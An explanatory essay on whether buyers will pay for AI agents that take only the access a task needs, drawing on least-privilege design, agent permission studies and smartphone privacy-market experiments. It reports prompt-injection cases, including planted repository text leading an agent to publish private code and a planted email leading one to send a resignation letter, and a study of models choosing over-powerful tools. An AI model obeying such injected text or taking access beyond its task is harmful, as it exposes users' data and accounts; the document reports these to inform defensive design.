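# Will markets reward AI agents that deliberately take less access?

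## What taking less access means and what would make a buyer choose it

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model and tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card to carry out tasks for a user. Its *access* is all the data, accounts, tools and device functions it can use. A *limited-access agent* holds only the access its current task needs, even if the user would grant more. A *broad-access agent* holds most or all of its user's access all the time. The two compete for the same users, and the broad one can usually do more. Whether a company can stay in business selling the limited one depends on what buyers notice, what they pay for and who bears the loss when something goes wrong.

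### One booking, two agents

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses booking a flight as a worked example. The agent needs a reservation tool, the traveller's name and date of birth, and a way to pay; the dates and cities come from the request itself. It doesn't need the user's inbox. Yet developers often give agents unrestrained access because, according to the paper, an agent can only use tools and data it has been made aware of, and nobody knows in advance which ones a request will need.

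| | Limited-access version | Broad-access version |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details | Name and date of birth | Every stored record, including the passport number |
| Payment | A token for one approved purchase | The saved card number |
| Web | The reservation tool | The whole browser, signed in to the user's accounts |
| Calendar | Free or busy on the travel dates | Every entry, with the power to change it |
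| Messages and contacts | None | Inbox, chat apps and address book |
| Departure city | Whatever the user types | The phone's location sensor |
| After the booking | Nothing | All of the above |

Engineers can already build something close to the middle column. On November 12, 2026, the travel technology firm Travelport, the start-up Booked AI, the payment-data firm Basis Theory and Mastercard announced that an agent had searched for, booked and paid for a real airline ticket, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). Basis Theory kept the card details in a vault, and the agent never saw the number. The traveller approved the exact itinerary and price beforehand. If the transaction had differed from either, the payment would have stopped, and any further purchase would have needed new consent. The companies called it a demonstration and gave no launch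 date, so it is not yet evidence of demand.

The broader access in the right-hand column also appeals to buyers. In a talk covered by Computer Weekly, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, described an agent that books a restaurant. It needs the browser to find the restaurant, and the contact list and messages to tell the user's friends. Whittaker meant the example as a warning, but it also shows why people want such an agent. With the same access, an agent booking a flight could avoid a clash with a meeting mentioned only in an email, then text the person collecting the traveller at the airport.

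### Least privilege

The idea behind the limited version is *least privilege*, one of eight design principles for secure systems that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege. In their opening example, an airline's reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, while a boarding clerk may also print the passenger list. The airline might keep that list from the reservation clerk so that a police request for it reaches the right manager.

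Two of the other principles apply to agents. Under *fail-safe defaults*, a program has no access until somebody grants it, so a mistake tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, rather than unintended access that goes undetected. *Psychological acceptability* requires protection to be easy enough that people use it routinely and correctly.

The principle of least privilege already covers AI. Rijo (2026) notes in *Least-privilege access* that the US standards agency NIST applies it to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users". But organisations mostly fail to follow it. Rijo cites a Microsoft finding that people and programs used under 5% of the cloud permissions they had been granted. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites another vendor's analysis that put the figure at 1%.

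For an agent, "least" has to mean several things at once. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels, and the flight booking has a use for each:

- Tools: the agent sees a reservation tool and no email tool.
- Calls: it can start a payment only once the user has picked a flight.
- Arguments: the payment covers this passenger, this route and this price.
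- Data: the calendar returns "busy" without the name of the meeting.
- Delegation: a helper agent that compares hotels does not inherit the payment token.

An agent usually has to be designed to take less access, because many models don't limit themselves unprompted. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could complete it, three of them more powerful than necessary. For example, a model answering a question about the calendar might use a calendar reader or a tool that also opened the user's email and files. Six of the eleven models used an over-powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed under 10%. Connection errors made the use of over-powerful tools more common. GPT-5.2 chose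 one immediately in only 5 cases, but did so in 35 cases after trying two narrower tools.

Stronger models may well choose better, but if even a well-behaved model has access to the user's whole inbox, an attacker who takes control of the agent can use that access. Attackers usually do this through *prompt injection*, in which somebody plants text on a web page or in an email and the model mistakes it for an instruction. Parkinson and colleagues describe a case on GitHub, the code-hosting site. A user connects a coding assistant with an ordinary access token, which gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes only two read-only tools. In a reported attack, an instruction hidden in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. A token that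 could only read the one repository would have prevented that, but the agent could not have used it for the user's next job, fixing a failed build, which requires writing code.

### Limits on reach and limits on action

Developers can limit an agent by restricting what it can reach, or by giving it broad access and requiring approval before it acts. Saltzer and Schroeder used separate terms for these. A "permission" is a form of allowed access, and a "prescript" is a rule to follow before access, which gives a human the chance to judge whether the access is needed.

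OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for its coding agent Codex, makes the same distinction. A *sandbox*, a closed environment around the program, limits what Codex can technically do. By default, Codex can write only in the current project folder and has no network connection. A separate approval policy sets when Codex must stop and ask, for example before it leaves the sandbox. OpenAI's web browser Atlas, introduced in 2025, also has both kinds of control. In "logged out mode", the agent browses without the user's accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that "Watch mode" makes the user confirm sensitive steps such as payments or messages. Willison quotes OpenAI's security chief recommending logged-out mode for any task that needs no account. An agent in that mode could search for fares but could not pay with a stored airline account.

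A limit on reach rules out some of what the agent could do, but requires no attention from the user as long as the task stays inside the limit. A limit on action leaves every task possible but interrupts the user with *permission prompts*, which ask them to allow or refuse something. Wu and colleagues argue that constant prompts are incompatible with the automation people want from agents, and users who see too many begin to approve them without reading.

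OpenAI published an illustrative snapshot of its own use of Codex on its alignment blog. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. If a person took five seconds over each approval, approving the 720 would take an hour and approving all 10,000 would take almost fourteen.

An agent that has access to everything and asks before each step is therefore still a broad-access agent. It may be safer, but its prompts protect the user only as far as the user reads them. Narrowing an agent's access too far also adds prompts, because the agent has to keep asking for more. For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes judging such systems by their wrongful refusals and the burden they place on users, as well as by the attacks they stop.

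### The buyer's condition

Put in money per year, a buyer who weighs all this should choose the limited agent if

b > u + f + p

Here b is the reduction in expected loss that the buyer notices, counting only losses the buyer would personally bear. The value of the tasks the agent can no longer do is u, the cost of interruptions and setup is f, and p is how much more the limited agent costs than the broad one. If the limited agent is cheaper, p is negative, which works in its favour.

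Only differences between the limited agent and the broad one affect u. For example, United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for travellers, citing security risks and federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). This ban shuts out both agents, so it adds nothing to u.

Suppose, for illustration, that a broad-access agent gives its user a 2% chance each year of losing $2,000, and a limited-access agent lowers that chance to 0.5%. The expected yearly loss falls from $40 to $10, so b is $30.

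Now suppose the developer gets this protection through ten prompts a day, each taking five seconds, on 250 days a year. That adds up to 12,500 seconds, or nearly three and a half hours, so at $30 an hour f is about $104. The agent fails the test by $74, even before counting its price. It would still fail if the protection were worth another $40 a year to other people and a government credited the buyer with that amount, because the total benefit would be $70, which is less than $104.

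A second developer gets the same protection by silently withholding access that most tasks never use. The agent shows no prompts, so f is roughly zero, and the user loses a few conveniences worth $10 a year. A buyer would choose this agent at any premium under $20.

At these values the buyer breaks even at 14.4 seconds of attention a working day, or fewer than three prompts. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) makes the same calculation for security advice in general. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, advice that takes every user more than 0.98 seconds a day wastes more time than the attack does.

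The result depends on the size of the loss. With $10,000 at stake instead of $2,000, b rises to $150, and even the prompting agent comes out $46 ahead before subtracting its price. People who keep company secrets or large balances where an agent can access them are in a similar position.

The best available measurements give some reason to doubt that a u of $10 is realistic. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small model to read a task description and grant only the permissions the task required, using 600 office tasks from an invented company. With dangerous permissions counting for more, limits set task by task removed 84.4% of the exposure, compared with 27.9% for limits based on an employee's department. But 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, in the same role, cut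 that to 11% but granted more unneeded permissions.

If an agent's work is worth $200 a year and a limited version fails at 21% of it, u is $42 and a buyer has no reason to pay more for the limited agent than for the broad one. At 11%, u is $22, and $8 of the benefit remains. Noyan notes that a blocked task can also end in a request to the user for the missing permission, which turns part of u into f. The 84.4% is also a share of permissions, and the dollar losses tied to those permissions are unknown. Still, from these figures, it seems that a silent limit must also be accurate. That is much easier for booking flights, which requires nearly the same access every time, than for general office work.

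### Why the benefit can be too small

Buyers may place little value on protection. Herley argues that users who ignore security advice are behaving rationally, because the advice demands daily effort from everyone, while few people become victims. Users' own direct losses from phishing, the theft of passwords through fake websites, averaged less than a dollar a year per user. If people think about agents the same way and are right about the risk, a market full of broad-access agents gives them what they want.

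A different problem arises if buyers would value the protection but cannot see it. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows what happens when only sellers know the quality of the goods, using the example of used cars, where "lemons" are the bad ones. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. Every car should change hands, since buyers value each one more than its owner does. But at a price P, only owners whose cars are worth less than P to them will sell, so the average car on offer has quality P/2 and is worth three quarters of P to a buyer. No buyer will pay P for that, and since this is true at any price, trade stops altogether.

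Anderson and Moore applied this to software in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). Vendors claim that their products are secure, but buyers have no reason to believe them, so buyers will not pay extra for security and vendors will not spend extra on it. The silent agent from the example has the same problem because buyers cannot see its restraint. If they suspect that half of all "takes only what it needs" claims are false, they expect $15 of protection on average and $5 of lost convenience, and will pay a premium of at most $10 instead of up to $20. An honest developer whose restrictions cost $12 a user then drops out, which raises the share of false claims and lowers the premium further. Prompts have drawbacks, but they at least show the user that the agent's access is limited. Akerlof lists institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names that customers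 can punish by going elsewhere, and licences.

The loss may also fall on somebody else. Economists call this an *externality*, a cost or benefit to people who are not party to the purchase. Anderson and Moore retell economist Hal Varian's observation about antivirus software in 2000. A consumer might well spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping their hard disk. But the typical virus of the time used the machine to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft, and few people will spend $20 to prevent that.

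A broad-access agent creates externalities of its own. When it reads its user's messages, it also reads what other people wrote, and they didn't choose the agent. Whittaker said that an agent's access to Signal contacts and messages would be an "attack vector" that defeats the purpose of the app (Fortune, 2025). Banks also bear part of the cost. Herley (2009) described US rules on electronic transfers that capped a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers at $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days. Under such a cap, the user in the example saves 1.5% of $50, or 75 cents a year. The limited agent still prevents $30 of expected loss, but nearly all of that saving goes to the bank, which doesn't choose the agent.

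These explanations call for different remedies. Better information helps a buyer who would pay for protection but cannot recognise it, though not one who recognises it and bears none of the loss.

### How economists measure what buyers want

*Willingness to pay* is the most a person would give up to gain a protection they lack. If someone's agent can read every message, their willingness to pay is the highest yearly fee they would accept for an agent that can't.

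*Willingness to accept* is the least a person would take to give up a protection they already have, such as the smallest discount that would persuade someone whose agent can't read their inbox to let it do so. People usually ask for more to give up a protection than they would pay to get it, so a study's result depends on which amount it measures.

*Stated preference* is what people say they would choose, for example in a survey, and *revealed preference* is what their actual choices show. Someone can tell a researcher that an agent should never see their email, then connect the account that same evening to save ten minutes. Making an actual choice means giving something up, which stating a preference does not, but the choice may still reflect haste or ignorance as much as a settled view.

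The *default effect* is the tendency to keep whatever setting is already in place. If a booking agent arrives with inbox access switched off, many users will leave it off, including many who would have left it on if it had arrived that way. Most users never work out b, u, f and p, so whoever sets the default has a lot of influence over whether the agent gets access.

### Privacy purchases as evidence

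Limited-access agents are too new to have much of a sales record, so the closest evidence comes from privacy. Researchers and companies have long offered people similar products that take less of their data in exchange for a little more money or trouble. Limited-access agents face the same obstacles as these products, because buyers can rarely check what a seller does with their data and part of the harm is to their friends and contacts.

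Experience with privacy could either understate or overstate b for agents. It may understate b, at least among people who have suffered or heard of an incident with an agent, because an agent's mistake can be sudden and obvious, while a person whose browsing history ends up with an advertiser may never find out. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal OpenAI test in which an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The agent later came across the email during a routine task, followed its hidden instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. A victim would know within hours what had happened and which product had done it.

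It probably understates u as well, because a shopper who refuses tracking cookies gets the same shoes, while an agent with less access can often do less for its user. The security journalist Brian Krebs observed on Krebs on Security (2026) that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life. How far the two errors cancel out depends on the task. A flight-booking agent loses little by staying out of the inbox, so greater fear of a visible disaster could tip buyers toward the limited version. But people who buy an assistant to run their inbox are paying mostly for its access to that inbox.

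## Smartphone apps: did buyers pay for fewer permissions?

The closest precedent for a market in limited-access agents is Google's Android app store, where competing apps requested different amounts of access and buyers could see how much. Kummer and Schulte (2018), in *When Private Information Settles the Bill*, studied this market as it stood in 2012. Developers could choose from 136 *permissions*, each of which let an app use a particular feature or type of data, such as the phone's location, its microphone or the owner's contacts. The store showed the permissions an app requested before installation, and users had to accept all of them or not install the app.

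The permission list was more reliable than a privacy promise because Android enforced it. An app that didn't list permission to send text messages could not send them. Honest developers could therefore prove that their app had limited access, which removes part of the problem Akerlof described.

Apps also let researchers study the effect of price almost on its own. In the buyer's condition, b > u + f + p, u is zero for an app that does the same job with fewer permissions, and f is zero because the app adds no prompts. The buyer only has to value the protection, b, more than the extra price, p.

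### Free apps and their paid twins

Kummer and Schulte collected data on nearly every app in the store, about 300,000, each month from April to September 2012, and checked in 2014 which had survived. They drew on earlier security research to identify 25 permissions as privacy-sensitive because they reveal the user's identity, location, profile or communications. Half of the free apps used at least one of these, compared with 28% of the paid apps.

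That gap could exist because free and paid apps do different things, so the researchers also compared free and paid versions of the same app from the same developer. They found 7,211 such pairs by matching names, then checked descriptions by hand until they had 354 pairs with no visible difference in function. In 208 of these, both versions asked for the same number of sensitive permissions. The free version asked for more in 142 pairs, and the paid version in only 4.

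In 40% of the matched pairs, the free app took access it didn't need, since its paid twin worked without it. The likely reasons are advertising and the trade in user data. Across the store, being free was associated with sensitive permissions only among apps that could also connect to the internet, which an app must do to send data to anyone.

### What a sensitive permission cost in demand

Google published installations only in wide brackets, such as 101 to 500, so Kummer and Schulte measured demand mainly by the number of new ratings each month. Apps with a sensitive permission had about 6.5% less demand, after controlling for price, category, average rating, harmless permissions and other features. Among 6,619 apps that changed their sensitive permissions during the five months, the difference was 5.9%. Kummer and Schulte summarise the effect as up to 6%. Without the controls, sensitive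 permissions made no apparent difference to demand. Apps that do more tend to ask for more permissions and attract more users, which can hide any dislike of the permissions themselves.

Other work on the store shows the same reversal. *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (2016) reports that apps with up to a million downloads used about three permissions on average, while those with a billion or more used 8.5. But an analysis in *Regulating AI* (2019) found that apps with more permissions had fewer downloads after controlling for price, category, ratings and developer. So popular apps requested more permissions, but probably not because users preferred apps that did.

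A comparison with Apple's store, which did not show permissions before installation, gives some evidence that Android users were reacting to the list itself. Kummer and Schulte found 192 apps, mostly successful ones, with 2012 download rankings in both stores. Relative to their position on Apple, apps with sensitive permissions did about 13 places worse on Android. On Apple's store these apps were ahead, with an average rank of 50 against 59 for the others, while on Android both groups averaged 52. Disclosure seems to have removed the lead of the apps that took more access, without putting the other apps ahead. The sample is small and the result only weakly significant.

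The average also hides large differences:

- Among medical and health apps, a sensitive permission went with about 15% less demand, against 6% for all other apps.
- Among apps rated for more mature users, the figure was 11%, against 5% for those suitable for children.
- Apps with more than 75,000 installations showed no loss at all, and neither did apps that published a privacy policy in the store.
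- Permissions for location and for profile data lowered demand. Permission to "read phone state and identity", which lets an app identify the phone's user, went with higher demand. Kummer and Schulte suspect that few people recognised it as intrusive.

The exemption for popular apps matters most for agents. Kummer and Schulte suggest that people who cannot judge a permission list rely on familiar names, so a well-known developer can gather data without losing users, while an unknown one loses users by asking for it. A start-up might therefore need to limit its agent's access just to be considered. It would gain much less from pointing out that a famous rival takes everything, because buyers tend to forgive the rival for it.

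### Why a paid private app looked unviable

Kummer and Schulte conclude that selling a privacy-preserving app for a small payment was "not viable for most contexts or applications", because demand responded so little to permissions. Their estimates imply that a buyer would pay 2 to 3 euro cents to avoid sensitive permissions, while developers gave up roughly 24 to 30 cents in price to have such access. If both figures were right, a developer who dropped the access would lose about ten times what a buyer would pay to avoid it.

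The buyers' figure does not follow from their own equation, however. Leaving out the other controls, the equation is

ln(demand) = constant − 0.065 × (any sensitive permission) − 0.071 × ln(price)

A sensitive permission lowers demand for an app by 6.5%, as much as raising the price of a €2 app to about €5 would. Kummer and Schulte put the equivalent price increase at 0.9%, or about 2 cents on a €2 app, because they divide 0.065 by 0.071 and read the result, about 0.9, as a percentage. But price enters as a logarithm, so a 1% price increase lowers demand by only 0.07%.

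A value of €3 is also hard to believe. It comes from an estimate in which buyers hardly react to price, and Kummer and Schulte warn that buyers look less sensitive to price than they are because good apps can charge more. The loss of demand is a firmer result than any sum of money derived from it. They regard the estimated loss as a lower bound, since better apps may also ask for more permissions and lose fewer users by doing so.

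Their conclusion has better support in the twins' installation figures. In a broader set of 1,999 pairs, matched by code size and length of description, the free version gained an average of 8,213 new installations a month and the paid version gained 93. The paid versions cost €1.37 on average, of which the developer kept 70%, so 93 sales brought in about €89. The free version would match that by earning just over one cent from each new user. Installation counts are rough and a few hits pull up the averages, but new ratings show a similar gap, with 67 for the free version and 6 for the paid one.

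A developer who charged anything thus lost at least nine tenths of the audience, and dropping a sensitive permission won back about 6%. Most of the paid apps asked for as much access as their free twins, so these figures show the effect of charging rather than any distaste for privacy. They suggest that asking for fewer permissions had a better chance of succeeding as a feature of a free app than as a reason to pay.

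For agents, this result depends on how rivals earn money. A limited-access agent that costs $5 a month and competes with a free, ad-supported one is like the paid twin. If both charge the same subscription, the price difference p is zero, and even a preference as weak as app buyers' would bring the limited agent some customers.

### Four apps side by side, and one alone

Market data show how people reacted to permissions as Google's app store displayed them. In *Choice Architecture and Smartphone Privacy* (2012), Egelman, Felt and Wagner tested whether a different layout would change that reaction. They counted ten steps in the real store from a first search to the permissions of a second app. The user had to open one app, read its description, go on to its permissions, back out twice and start again with the next app.

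In their first experiment, the researchers showed 483 people in the United States four similar apps side by side, with prices and permissions visible, and asked which one they would be most willing to buy. They rotated the names, icons, descriptions and screenshots so that these would not favour any one version.

| Price | Access requested | People choosing it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.99 | Internet | 120 | 25% |
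| $1.49 | Internet, location | 74 | 15% |
| $0.99 | Internet, audio recording | 77 | 16% |
| $0.49 | Internet, location, audio recording | 212 | 44% |

A quarter of the participants were thus willing to pay $1.99 instead of $0.49 for the app with the least access. This is the most encouraging number in the literature on apps, but careless answers could account for part of it. Although the choices as a whole were clearly not random, random choices among the four options would also have given each about 120 votes. When the researchers asked what had influenced people, permissions came first for 46% of the $1.99 group, or roughly 55 of the 483 participants. Nobody paid anything, and Egelman and colleagues call their results upper bounds.

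The second experiment was closer to an ordinary visit to the app store. The researchers posed as a developer seeking testers for an unreleased app and showed each of 353 Android users a single app priced at $0.99. Depending on the participant, the app requested internet access alone, internet access plus contacts, location or photos, or all four. Participants then bid the payment they would need to install and use the app. The lowest bids won, but winners' payments did not depend on their own bids, so participants had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

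Only access to contacts raised the bids; access to location or photos had no measurable effect on them. None of the permissions changed the retail price participants suggested, which stayed close to the displayed $0.99. Participants named cost as their main consideration whichever permissions the app requested.

The results suggest that comparison makes people care about access, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. One measured what people would buy and the other what they would accept as payment, and location was the only sensitive permission in both. But willingness to accept usually exceeds willingness to pay, so the second experiment should have produced the stronger reaction. It produced the weaker one, which makes the difference in layout a more likely explanation.

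*Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process* (2013) tested this more directly with a new, short "Privacy Facts" display, which people saw while they were still choosing an app instead of after they had picked one. In a laboratory study with 20 people and an online experiment with 366, the display helped people choose apps that requested fewer permissions. It was both earlier and clearer than Google's list, so either change, or both, could explain the effect. Real downloads also provide some evidence. *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2024) found that after Apple introduced standard privacy labels, the average iPhone app lost 14% of its weekly downloads relative to its Android version.

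### What people said each permission was worth

*The Value of Online Privacy* (Savage and Waldman, 2013) estimated how much people would pay to keep each type of data from an app. Interviewers questioned 1,726 people in seven American cities, at home or in public places. They demonstrated a real app, explained what its permissions allowed, and offered five new versions that did the same thing but differed in price, advertising and access. Participants chose their favorite of the six and said whether they would actually buy it.

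From these choices, Savage and Waldman estimated how much each feature lowered an app's appeal. Access to location lowered it by 0.317 units and each extra dollar of price by 0.266. Dividing the first by the second gives $1.19, the price increase that would put people off as much as revealing their location. The same calculation for the other permissions gave these one-time payments per app:

| Information concealed | Whole sample | Weighted to match US ages and education |
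|---|---|---|
| Contacts | $4.05 | $3.38 |
| Text messages | $3.58 | $3.00 |
| Browser history | $2.28 | $2.21 |
| Phone's identification number | $1.75 | $1.65 |
| Location | $1.19 | $0.81 |

The ranking of permissions is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts. Contacts ranked first in Savage and Waldman's study and were the only permission that affected bids in the auction. Location ranked last in the study and did not affect bids. People seem to care most about access that exposes what they write and whom they know, which is also what a general-purpose assistant requests first. The ranking stayed much the same when Savage and Waldman divided their sample by age, income, education or sex, but the amounts varied: women valued concealing their location at $1.99 and men at $0.57.

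The sums look too large for the market of the time. About 44% of the smartphone users in the sample had never paid for an app, and the median price among those who had was $0.99. By these estimates, a typical customer would have paid four times that to keep an address book private.

Part of the gap exists because participants didn't spend real money. Interviewers tried to limit this effect by asking for a commitment to buy, and told participants that the new versions would be on sale in about a month, but the versions did not exist. People who forget their budgets in an interview will seem to care less about price. This inflates every figure in the table, because each one is divided by how much people seemed to care about price.

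Unlike users of the store, interview participants also had each permission explained to them in plain language and knew that a version with less access would work just as well. In the store, a user comparing two weather apps might reasonably have assumed that the one that didn't request the phone's location was worse. Kummer and Schulte suggest that a long list of unstructured permissions may be no better than no information. If so, the interviews are a better guide than the market data to what informed buyers want, because the market data reflect choices made with the limited information in the store.

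### Few people read the list

Most users never looked at the permissions, which changes what the market results mean. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In both groups, 17% looked at the permissions. Of the people they watched, 42% did not know that the store listed permissions at all, and two of these had mistaken the page for legal terms.

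Even fewer people understood the permissions. Eight of the 302 people who took a three-question quiz (under 3%) got every answer right, although about half of all answers contained at least one correct choice. Google's wording caused some of the confusion. The store listed the permission to place phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it let an app make calls.

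Some users had learned to ignore the permissions page. Three people in the laboratory said they used to read permissions but had stopped, and one no longer worried about location access because so many of her apps requested it. About 90% of apps triggered a warning. An agent store that flagged nearly every product would probably teach users to ignore its warnings too.

If only the 17% who looked could react, the 6% drop in total demand would mean that about a third of them went elsewhere. This is only a rough estimate, because it combines two small samples with data on a whole market. But it suggests that demand for restraint was weak at least partly because buyers weren't paying attention, which a store can do something about.

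Felt and colleagues hoped that the attentive minority would protect everyone else by writing reviews, and 88% of the people they watched did consult reviews. But *An Empirical Study on User Reviews Targeting Mobile Apps' Security & Privacy* (2020) found that only 0.5% of 2.2 million reviews of 539 leading Android apps concerned security or privacy. At that rate, a person who reads 20 reviews has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one such comment.

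### What an agent store would have to show

If a store for AI agents copied Android's permission page, developers would probably get the same small reward for requesting less access as they did on Android, and lose it once they were well known. The experiments suggest a different design.

An agent's access would have to appear in the search results, next to price and rating, so that a person looking for a booking agent sees at once that one reads email and another doesn't. Egelman and colleagues recommend letting people compare products on only the permissions that worry them. By that rule, the list would include an agent's ability to read messages but not its internet connection, which every agent has.

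The wording would have to describe consequences. "Mail access" could mean finding one airline confirmation or reading ten years of letters, and it could include the power to send. *The Impact of Data Privacy on Users' Smartphone App Adoption Decisions* (Bemmann and Mayer, 2024) surveyed 100 smartphone users and found them especially critical of apps that could act on their behalf and of apps that collected the content of their communications. Data about wallets and accounts raised the most concern. Agents do all of these things, so b should be higher for them than for the games and weather apps of 2012. But participants were more willing to adopt an app that promised to make them productive, which is the main promise of a broad-access agent.

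A store would therefore need to show how well each product works with the access it requests, which Android never did. The paid twins proved that much of the access was unnecessary, but only researchers who compared the apps by hand could see this. A store could run the same set of tasks on every agent and publish the results. In an invented example, one agent sees the traveller's name, date of birth and a single payment, and completes 94 of 100 test bookings. Another reads all email and contacts, can send messages, and completes 96. A buyer who saw both listings could judge whether two more bookings in a hundred are worth the extra access. Without the test results, many buyers would assume that the agent with less access is worse.

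None of this would help if the listings were false. Android's list was accurate because the operating system enforced it, and an agent store would need similar control over accounts and tools that often belong to other companies. Where it lacks that control, an outside certificate might partly make up for it. Kummer and Schulte propose a simple label, such as a traffic light, partly because it would help unknown developers compete with established ones. They also warn that the label could reduce what developers earn from data and so make free apps harder to finance.

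A store owner that makes money from advertising, or sells a broad-access agent of its own, has little reason to build such a page. In 2014, Google made its permission screen less informative for a time by replacing the explanations with the names of broad groups, and users had to open each group to see the details. From 2016, newer versions of Android let people withdraw individual permissions after installing an app. Careful users could then get some of what a restrained app offered at no extra price, so developers had less to sell.

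## Shopping experiments and consent-or-pay: what people pay for privacy

Android apps differed in many ways besides their permissions, so it is hard to isolate what users thought of the permissions. Researchers can avoid this problem by letting people buy the same product from shops that treat personal data differently. Buyers then weigh only b against p, as with apps that do the same job. The results of these experiments seem to contradict each other.

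### Same product, different shop

In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2007), Tsai, Egelman and colleagues paid people in Pittsburgh $45 to buy batteries and a vibrator online with their own credit cards. Each item cost about $15, and participants kept the change. A search engine listed real shops in order of price. The cheapest shop had no privacy rating. The next three charged roughly 25, 50 and 75 cents more and had low, medium and high ratings.

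One group saw the privacy ratings as rows of green boxes. Another saw the same boxes but believed they showed how accessible each site was to people with poor sight. A control group saw no boxes. On average, people who saw privacy ratings paid 59 cents more than the control group for the batteries and 62 cents more for the vibrator. The accessibility boxes made no significant difference, so people were reacting to the privacy information rather than to an attractive symbol.

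The effect was large but came from few people. According to INFORMS's press release for the journal version, *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), 47.4% of those who saw privacy ratings bought their batteries from a top-rated shop, against 5.6% of the control group. Those percentages match nine buyers out of 19 and one out of 18. The researchers also excluded the 12.5% of volunteers who saw little or no privacy risk in online shopping.

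Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2010) got almost the opposite result in *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*. They offered 225 students in Berlin a €7 subsidy towards a DVD from either of two branches of one retailer. The "Frankfurt" branch required the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while "Cologne" asked for year of birth and favourite colour. The two order forms lay side by side. When Frankfurt was €1 cheaper, 39 of the 42 buyers chose it. When prices were equal, 15 chose Frankfurt and 17 Cologne.

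The equal split is the more discouraging result, because the Frankfurt customers gained nothing by revealing their income. They had also noticed what they were giving up, since all 13 who rated the shop's privacy practices were dissatisfied with them. But with only 32 purchases, the 17-to-15 split is consistent with anywhere from about 36% to 69% of customers preferring the less intrusive shop.

A larger experiment with cinema tickets suggests that the true figure may be towards the top of that range. For *Study on monetising privacy*, Jentzsch, Preibusch and Harasser (2012) invited 443 people to a Berlin laboratory, where they could buy tickets from two sellers. Both sellers required a name, a date of birth and an email address. Depending on the version of the experiment, the more intrusive seller also asked for a mobile phone number or permission to send marketing emails. Preibusch's summary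 in *Privacy economics*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that the less intrusive seller won between 62% and 83% of the market at equal prices. When that seller charged 50 cents more, 29% of buyers paid to keep their phone number private, but only 9% paid to avoid marketing emails.

### Why some buyers paid and others did not

| Experiment | What the private shop offered | Extra price | Share choosing it |
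|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues, ratings visible | A top privacy rating | About 75 cents | 47% |
| Tsai and colleagues, no ratings | The same policy, unmarked | About 75 cents | 6% |
| Beresford and colleagues | No question about income | €1 | 7% |
| Jentzsch and colleagues | No phone number required | €0.50 | 29% |
| Jentzsch and colleagues | No marketing emails | €0.50 | 9% |

Shoppers could see from the ratings which seller was better on privacy before they chose, so they didn't have to work it out from a policy or a form. Beresford and colleagues deliberately avoided drawing attention to privacy, and they cite this as a difference from the earlier study. Their buyers saw both forms but had to decide for themselves whether telling a DVD shop their income mattered, and seeing the difference was evidently not enough to make most of them act on it.

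The kind of data probably mattered too. People can easily imagine the calls that might follow from giving a shop their phone number, but the harm from revealing their income is harder to picture. This could explain why some people paid to protect their number even without a privacy rating. The experiments also differed in their price gaps, products and participants, and none tested all these explanations against each other.

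In the cinema results, three times as many buyers paid to withhold their phone number as paid for a promise not to send advertising to their email address. A seller cannot misuse a number it never receives, but buyers who have already given their email address have to rely on the promise. Unwanted calls are more annoying than unwanted emails, which may explain some of the gap, but the result also fits the idea that buyers trust a limit on access more than a promise of restraint. An agent with no connection to the inbox may therefore be easier to sell than one that has the connection and comes with a promise not to use it.

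### Paying for protection and being paid to give it up

Shoppers in these experiments did not start out with privacy. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) showed that whether people start with privacy can affect their choice more than the price does.

Their assistants approached women at the entrances of two clothing shops in a Pittsburgh mall and offered them a gift card for completing a survey. The card was either a $10 anonymous card or a $12 card that linked the shopper's name to her purchases. Some shoppers received one card and could swap it for the other, while others simply chose. The alternatives were always the same, but as Acquisti and colleagues report, the share of shoppers who ended up with the anonymous card varied more than fivefold:

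| Starting position | Took or kept the anonymous card |
|---|---|
| Already had the anonymous card | 52.1% |
| Free choice, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Free choice, identified card described first | 26.7% |
| Already had the identified card | 9.7% |

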